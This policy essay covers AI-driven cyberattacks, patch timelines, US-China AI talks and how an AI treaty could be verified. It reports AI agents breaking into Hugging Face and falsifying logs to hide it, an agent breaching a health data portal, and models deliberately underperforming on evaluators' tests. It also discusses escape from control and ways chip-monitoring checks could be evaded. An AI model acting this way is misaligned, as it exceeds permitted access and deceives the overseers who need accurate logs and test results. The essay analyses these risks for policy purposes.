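Epoch AI's estimated cyber lag of six to seven months gives defenders about 200 days. Anthropic found that a serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Companies then have to install the patch. For critical flaws, this took a median of 43 days last year, up from 32 in 2024, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). At that pace, if a flaw were reported on the first day, half of the affected companies would have installed the fix by day 57.

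The other half are still exposed. The table shows how many companies are still exposed when attackers get the capability, assuming the number halves every 43 days once the patch is out.

| Time until attackers have the capability | Still exposed if the patch takes 14 days | Still exposed if the patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Under 1% | 1% |
| 6.5 months | 5% | 18% |
| 4 months | 18% | 60% |
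| 3 months | 29% | 98% |

These figures are rough and probably optimistic. Old industrial equipment may be difficult to patch at all, a security executive said in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Flaws also sit in a backlog before they are fixed. Anthropic expected its scans to find about 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, and maintainers had fixed 75 in the first six weeks or so after the launch. At ten times that pace, clearing the list would take nearly eight months.

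Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 more from 21 Windows patches. The slowest of the Windows exploits took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Attackers no longer need a closed model to exploit newly disclosed flaws. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The security firm Dream told Axios that an attacker had built an exploit within nine hours of a flaw's disclosure and aimed it at government customers. A company that takes 43 days to install a patch may be exposed for almost all of that time, however far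 ahead American models are.

Installing fixes faster would therefore help more than finding more flaws. If companies cut the median installation time from 43 days to 14, the 60 per cent in the table would fall to about 20 per cent.

### Attacks with cheap open models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined software for testing network security with cheap open models, or with AI access from illicit resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They broke into some organisations' systems and knocked some services offline.

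The attackers used no new flaws and, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, no known but unpatched ones either. Their tools searched for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly tried lists of weak passwords. Project Glasswing could have repaired every flaw it found without stopping these attacks, but better passwords and a second login check would have done more to prevent them.

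The NCSC's findings don't show how many attacks depended on open models. Free tools for automated attacks also appeared in 2026 and may have contributed as much to the rise. But other evidence shows that attackers find open models useful. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work. In August, Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

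### Why biology is harder

This policy is unusually well suited to software. The model that finds a flaw can help write the patch, and a company can send it to millions of machines within days. Biological defences take much longer. Even with enormous public funding, the first widely tested covid-19 vaccine took about 11 months to reach authorisation after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited longer for doses.

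Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Governments could begin screening and stockpiling within months, but the vaccines and antivirals need long research programmes with uncertain results.

The lag in biology may be no longer than the lag in hacking. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. If biological defences take years and the lag is a few months, governments have to start preparing them based on a forecast, before any model has the capability. Toner thought one such buffer had already begun, for models that help novices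 make known pathogens.

### Who gets early access

Selective release gives an advantage to whoever the developer selects. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are large American technology companies, and several sell security products that compete with those of firms Anthropic left out. Anthropic also benefits, since partners pay for the model once their free credits run out.

The US government can also cut off foreign defenders' access to frontier AI, as it did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this a growing security risk because such access is becoming part of national cyber defence.

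Z.ai used this complaint to promote GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. The argument has some merit. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems in July. Z.ai also followed Glasswing's example by giving selected security partners GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. But a two-week delay is only a third of the time the median company takes to install a patch.

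### Resilience as government policy

A programme like Glasswing could falsely reassure governments that companies are dealing with the problem. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed that restricting the best models could no longer keep these abilities from attackers. But infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

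Britain has done more, with £60 million for the first phase of a national automated defence system and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a government project that used frontier AI to check the state's own code and found hundreds of potential flaws. The NCSC still warns of a widening gap between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security.

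In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues make resilience one of seven areas for government action. They want to speed up the development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. They recommend only measures that would be cheap or clearly useful even if AI research never became automated enough to be dangerous. Faster software patching easily meets that standard because it also protects against ordinary criminals.

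They also want developers to disclose more about the capabilities of models still used only internally. This would give earlier warning, which is Toner's second way to lengthen the buffer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such models.

Fist and colleagues would also extend the American lead over China to gain more time. The table shows that with 12 months instead of four, nearly every company could install even a slow patch. But AISI estimates that the cyber lag had shortened by the summer of 2026.

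The policy also depends on a careful developer reaching the capability first. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview before an American laboratory did, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. Even when American companies lead, a rival state may be able to use its own laboratories' models before anyone publishes the weights. Defenders preparing for attacks by that state then have less time than the lag between public releases suggests.

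Toner expects adaptation to fail if several dangerous capabilities arrive at once within a few years. She limits her argument to people who misuse AI, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

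## Agreements and rules for several frontier countries

An AI system that escapes its developer's control may do damage in another country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the breach was an accident or an American attack.

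Once two countries have frontier AI, each can harm the other in this way, and neither can prevent it by regulating only its own companies. They can make agreements, but neither has much reason to rely on the other's promises without evidence. An agreement to report accidents requires little more than a hotline with competent staff, but an agreement to slow down requires inspectors inside some of the most secretive companies in both countries, because a government that kept its word while the other cheated could fall behind.

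### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

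President Trump agreed to a new dialogue on AI with China when he visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

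Beijing accepted within the week. Under the Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) quotes a passage from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) with nearly the same wording, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for the technology.

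China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men also lead the trade negotiations, and the ministry placed the dialogue under the same mechanism as those talks. This gives the dialogue senior attention, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

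Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state, which is too slow if an agent is moving through a hospital's network.

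A prompt call could stop the victim of an accident from retaliating. But the government that makes the call reveals something about what its companies' models can do. An attacker could also make the same call to gain time. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in a tense period if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it.

Bessent wants the dialogue to cover more than accidents. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also suggested discussing runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are sensible places to start, since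 neither government gains when a criminal group acquires such weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Xinhua's account does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration the same day, and none of its four points concerns AI, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). The White House had not yet published an account of the Trump-Xi meeting when that newsletter came out.

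On 20 November Bessent said in a television interview with CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. This was the most substantial result of the talks, but no written statement released afterwards included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement's scope is unclear because Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A missile defence system that fires automatically would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions.

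TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person might then approve every strike without really deciding anything. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the interview. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations", but he gave no details.

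Chinese warnings about AI have become more alarming. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, and its subject, global AI governance, also suited Beijing's diplomatic push to give the United Nations the central role in that area. Still, it weakens the argument that Chinese officials never think about losing control of AI.

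### Four proposals for going further

Proposals for stronger arrangements differ most in what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

| Proposal | Members | Obligations | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Companies, then democracies, then authoritarian states where possible | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI | Evaluators embedded in companies | National law for companies; the plan's outline names no penalty for states |
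| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States and China, then others | Slower development and publication of all AI research | Auditors, network monitoring, modified chips | "Mutually assured compute destruction" |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Allies first, then any state that accepts the safeguards | National rules that meet the agency's standards | Chip registry, usage reports, inspections | No imports of advanced chips |
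| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No formal members | No bid for AI dominance | Mainly intelligence gathering | Sabotage |

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The steps need not come in order, and he acknowledges that some may be much harder than others.

Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The agency would begin with joint tests of frontier models and later monitor safeguards and try out data centre inspections. It would also share the benefits of AI, so that members get something in return for accepting inspectors. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips.

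That threat could work on a country that has no chip industry and wants to build frontier models. It would work less well on China, which turned away most of the H200s it could have bought in 2026. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so an offer of better ones might still attract Beijing, but the United States would then have to sell its rival the chips that its export controls withhold.

The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, potentially decades, of extra time, compared with about a year if the United States stopped alone. A long agreement would also be dangerous, because both countries would have many chips they were not using for research. If each limited AI research to 5 per cent of its computing power, whoever left the agreement first could increase that research effort twentyfold almost at once. The group proposes mutually assured compute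 destruction, in which both sides would lose their computing power if the agreement collapsed, so neither could gain by leaving.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. They expect that if one state tried to gain decisive control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. In their view, fear of sabotage should stop any state from trying. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

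Deterrence of this kind needs less trust than a treaty but just as much information. Satellites can show a rival a huge data centre, but not an algorithm that makes the same chips ten times as useful. Two countries a few months apart in AI development would also struggle to tell an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. A government could start a war over an ordinary model if it strikes too early, but may be too late if it waits for certainty.

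### How each country could check on the other

Some checks establish where chips are. Belfield's chip agreement starts with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, followed by records of who holds it and random audits. An inspector could also estimate a chip's location. The inspector's server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

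A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip had not gone to Shenzhen, but a server in Hong Kong would have trouble distinguishing a chip in Hong Kong from one across the border in Shenzhen. A chip that is switched off can't respond, so the method can't distinguish a smuggled chip that is offline from one in a warehouse. Somebody might also extract a chip's key and use it to respond from another machine. The method doesn't identify who is using a chip over a network, and it covers Huawei's chips only if Beijing agrees.

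Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips, compare the count with the registry and look for signs of tampering, but only if they know the site exists. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, about 16,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in six months. They would draw perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre. As training became more efficient, developers would need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so inspectors would have to find smaller sites. The AI Futures Project calls computing power outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting it now. This seems right, because it is easier to register a chip as it leaves the factory than to find it five years later.

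Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Network taps, which measure traffic between machines, could add evidence because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results.

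Training is becoming harder to tell from ordinary use. In much of post-training, a model attempts tasks and produces text, just as it does for customers, and the developer later trains on the results. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could have an outside firm generate this text and send it back, or train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would ban both, but an inspector who saw only the chips would not know where the text went afterwards.

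Software can produce proof that a machine has run a particular program. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would struggle to fake this proof without physically tampering with its own machines, and considers such tampering unlikely. A state has more money, skill and control over the building that houses the machines, so a treaty would need hardware that is harder to tamper with. If governments don't prepare that hardware in advance, the group expects each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped training new models. Chips modified to run finished models but not train new ones would let both countries keep serving customers.

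Embedded evaluators would see the most, since they could question staff, follow a project from the start and test models before release. They could still miss an undisclosed second laboratory, and a model might deliberately do badly on their tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities.

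The main objection to foreign evaluators is that they could use their access to take a company's best methods home, whether they are Americans at DeepSeek or Chinese evaluators at OpenAI. Evaluators from a third country might arouse less suspicion, though both governments would have to agree on them. Plan A avoids most of this problem by making all AI research public, but that would be very expensive for a leading company.

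### Whether a large lead should come first

Trump argued after the September summit that the United States shouldn't share while it leads, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the lead at a year or more, at least four times as long as the lag Raschka measured in December. Amodei also wants a large lead, but he wants it to give democracies room to slow down.

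Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. A larger gap would not necessarily make Beijing more willing to accept limits, since the Soviet Union was years behind on the atomic bomb in 1946 and still rejected American terms for controlling it.

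The Chinese view is that seeking a lead makes agreement harder. Cui Fan, a trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage risks with China while keeping its advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That would leave the United States with less to offer in a bargain over chips.

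A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to separate these arguments. Suppose the winner of a race gets 1, the loser gets 0, and racing brings a probability r of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A government that puts its own chance of winning at p expects (1 − r)p from racing and will accept any deal worth more. If a deal divides the same prize of 1 safely between them, both can gain only if:

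(1 − r)(p_US + p_China) < 1

If Washington puts its chance at 80 per cent, Beijing puts its own at 50 per cent and both put r at 10 per cent, the left side is 1.17 and no deal satisfies both. If both raise their estimates of r to 30 per cent, the left side falls to 0.91 and a deal becomes possible.

A longer American lead makes an agreement more likely only if it lowers Beijing's confidence by more than it raises Washington's. Shared evidence of danger can help regardless of who is ahead, which is a good reason to exchange incident reports and test results now, whatever one thinks of export controls. But this calculation leaves out time. A follower that expects to catch up may wait for better terms, and so may a leader that expects to pull away.

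The events of 2026 show only that competition and limited talks can coexist. The United States announced its new limits on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. This was an easy test, because neither president had to give up anything important there. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*) that Beijing is prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. They also doubted that Trump could deliver as much after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

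In a negotiation over slowing AI training, China would probably ask the United States to relax its chip controls. The United States would then have to choose between keeping its lead and reaching an agreement, though it could delay the choice by promising to seek both.

### Writing national law for a changing lead

A treaty could take years, and governments will keep making rules for their own companies in the meantime. They should revise rules that protect a lead when that lead changes, but usually keep rules that reduce danger, such as requirements to test models and guard their weights. An accident with an American model is no less harmful when China has an equally good one.

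Scheduled reviews are the simplest way to keep a rule current, but an annual review is too slow if rivals are only three months behind. A law could also require a review whenever a foreign developer releases an important model. Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider rules that have stopped working, but a useful rule can also lapse by accident if the legislature is deadlocked, so expiry dates suit export restrictions better than safety duties. A foreign-availability test could trigger relief from export controls on models, if officials could decide in weeks instead of the four months the present procedure allows.

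Efficient followers can stay below compute thresholds, and thresholds based on capability would avoid this main weakness. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests so that companies can't easily prepare for them. The law would have to name a fixed version of the test, because a new version can change the measured gap between models. A rule that applied whenever rivals were within five points would have stopped applying in October, when Artificial Analysis' new index widened the best open model's gap from 3 points to 12.

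A country can also make its limits depend on what its rivals do. The AI Futures Project would first set the permitted risk at a level the United States could achieve alone, then tighten it if China regulated similarly and loosen it if China sped up. In the group's hypothetical example, each of three companies is allowed a risk of irreversible AI takeover of roughly 1 per cent a month, so the combined risk passes 40 per cent in about 17 months. The group calls this limit enormously high, and the example shows how little safety one country can achieve when its limit depends on how fast its rival moves.

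A less ambitious clause could build on Amodei's proposed wait before companies use a new model to build the next one:

> A developer must give the testing agency access to each new frontier model, and must wait 30 days before using it to help build another. The wait rises to 90 days if inspections show that every other country with a comparable model enforces the same wait. It falls to 14 days if a foreign model matches the best American one on the agency's unpublished tests, except for a developer whose stolen weights made the match possible. The agency compares models every three months, and within 14 days of any major foreign release. Duties to test models, protect weights and report incidents stay the same in every case. The waiting periods expire after two years unless Congress renews them.

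Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model on 1 March 2027 that equals the best American one. The agency confirms this by 15 March, and the wait falls from 30 days to 14. An American company that gave the agency its own new model on 25 February can start using it for research at once instead of on 27 March. Starting 12 days earlier won't restore a lost lead, but it spares the company a delay that the law treats as too long once a rival has caught up. The company still can't use the Chinese release as an excuse to drop its safety tests, even though the pressure to drop them would be greatest then.

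A less impressive release would not shorten the wait. For example, a model like Kimi K3 would not shorten it if the agency's tests included the hardest hacking tasks, however much excitement the release caused.

The clause works worst when the rival keeps an advance secret. The agency can't test a model that never leaves a Chinese laboratory, so American companies would still have to wait 30 days for each model even after they had fallen behind. Congress could let officials act on intelligence reports, but then anyone who disliked the wait would have a reason to exaggerate those reports. It may be better to accept the error, since it adds at most 16 days to the wait for each model.

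The draft also lacks a rule for when paragraphs 2 and 3 both apply, as they would if China enforced the 90-day wait and then caught up. Paragraph 2 should take priority, because a rival that waits just as long gains nothing from the American wait. Otherwise each country's progress would release the other from its limits, and an agreement could collapse even though both had kept it.
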